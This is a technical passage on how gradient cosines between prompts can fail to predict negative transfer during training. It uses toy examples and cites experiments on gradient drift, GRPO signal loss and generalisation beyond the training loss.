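The cosine between two prompts' gradients can change completely during training, so a cosine measured at the start can fail to predict negative transfer. Suppose prompt A's loss is half the squared distance from θ to (1, 0), and prompt B's is half the squared distance from θ to (0, 1). At (−1, −1), the directions that reduce the two losses fastest are (2, 1) and (1, 2), with a cosine of 0.8. Joint training moves θ to (0.5, 0.5), where the two directions are exact opposites, and stops there. The loss on each prompt is then 0.25, which is negative transfer because training on either prompt alone would have reduced its loss to zero.

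Strong gradient conflict late in training can also occur with little negative transfer. At any minimum of the joint loss for prompts A and B, their gradients sum to zero, so if the gradients are non-zero, they point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. This is true even if the best points for A and B are almost identical and each prompt's loss is barely above its own minimum.

*TraPO* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning with few labelled answers, derives that if two individual questions have well-aligned gradients, their success rates should improve in similar ways. The derivation assumes a small learning rate and nearly constant inner products between gradients. The second assumption fails in the example above.

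Measurements suggest that gradients change direction during training, but not completely. In Zhang and Cheng's experiments, the cosines after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.63 with the final cosines. In Yang and colleagues' training runs, the domains had similar cosines for about the first 50 steps. After that, questions about tables rose to the top of the ranking, while mathematics and code fell to the bottom. Their method can follow such changes because it keeps recalculating the cosines, but a forecast made before training can't.

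### Harm that later training reverses

Gradient conflict can correctly predict early harm but wrongly predict the final result. In the earlier two-prompt example, the gradient cosine stays at −0.6 throughout. If A starts at a success probability of 0.5 and B at 0.1, joint steps of size 1 first lower B to about 0.058 after 17 steps. By then A is at about 0.9 and its gradient has become small, so B starts to recover. B passes 0.1 again after about 40 steps and reaches 0.5 after about 60.

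Training on B alone would have taken it to 0.5 in 14 steps. A comparison at step 17 would therefore show severe negative transfer, while one after thousands of steps would show almost none.

Recovery is less certain when the trainer estimates gradients from sampled responses. At a success probability of 0.058, about 62% of groups of eight responses contain no correct response and so give GRPO no signal, compared with 43% at 0.1. A prompt outside the training set contributes no gradient, so its success probability recovers only if training on other prompts raises it. Harm is therefore more likely to be permanent for prompts the model rarely solves and for abilities the training set doesn't cover.

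### Effects that the training loss doesn't show

Most task studies calculate gradients on training examples but measure transfer on new ones. An update can raise a task's training loss and still improve the model's answers to new examples of that task.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that conflict sometimes helps by preventing a model from fitting its training examples too closely. To test this, they replaced the auxiliary task with a penalty on large parameters, a standard way to reduce such overfitting. The penalty's gradient can conflict with the target task's because it pulls the parameters away from the values that best fit the training data. Again, conflict didn't necessarily lower performance on new images.

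Mueller and colleagues found more directly that models with the same training loss can transfer differently. They trained a model on half of the clothing pictures and added the other half with either correct or randomly shuffled labels. Adding pictures with correct labels improved accuracy on new pictures, while adding them with shuffled labels reduced it. Both differences appeared early in training, when models were compared at the same training loss on the original half. The gradient of that loss predicts how fast the loss will fall, but this doesn't determine how well the model will classify new pictures.

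This problem is easier to avoid with single prompts. A researcher can calculate the gradient of the success probability on the test prompt, so the first-order rule directly predicts the change in that probability. The problem returns if the researcher calculates the gradient from one fixed correct response, because that response can become less likely even as the success probability rises.
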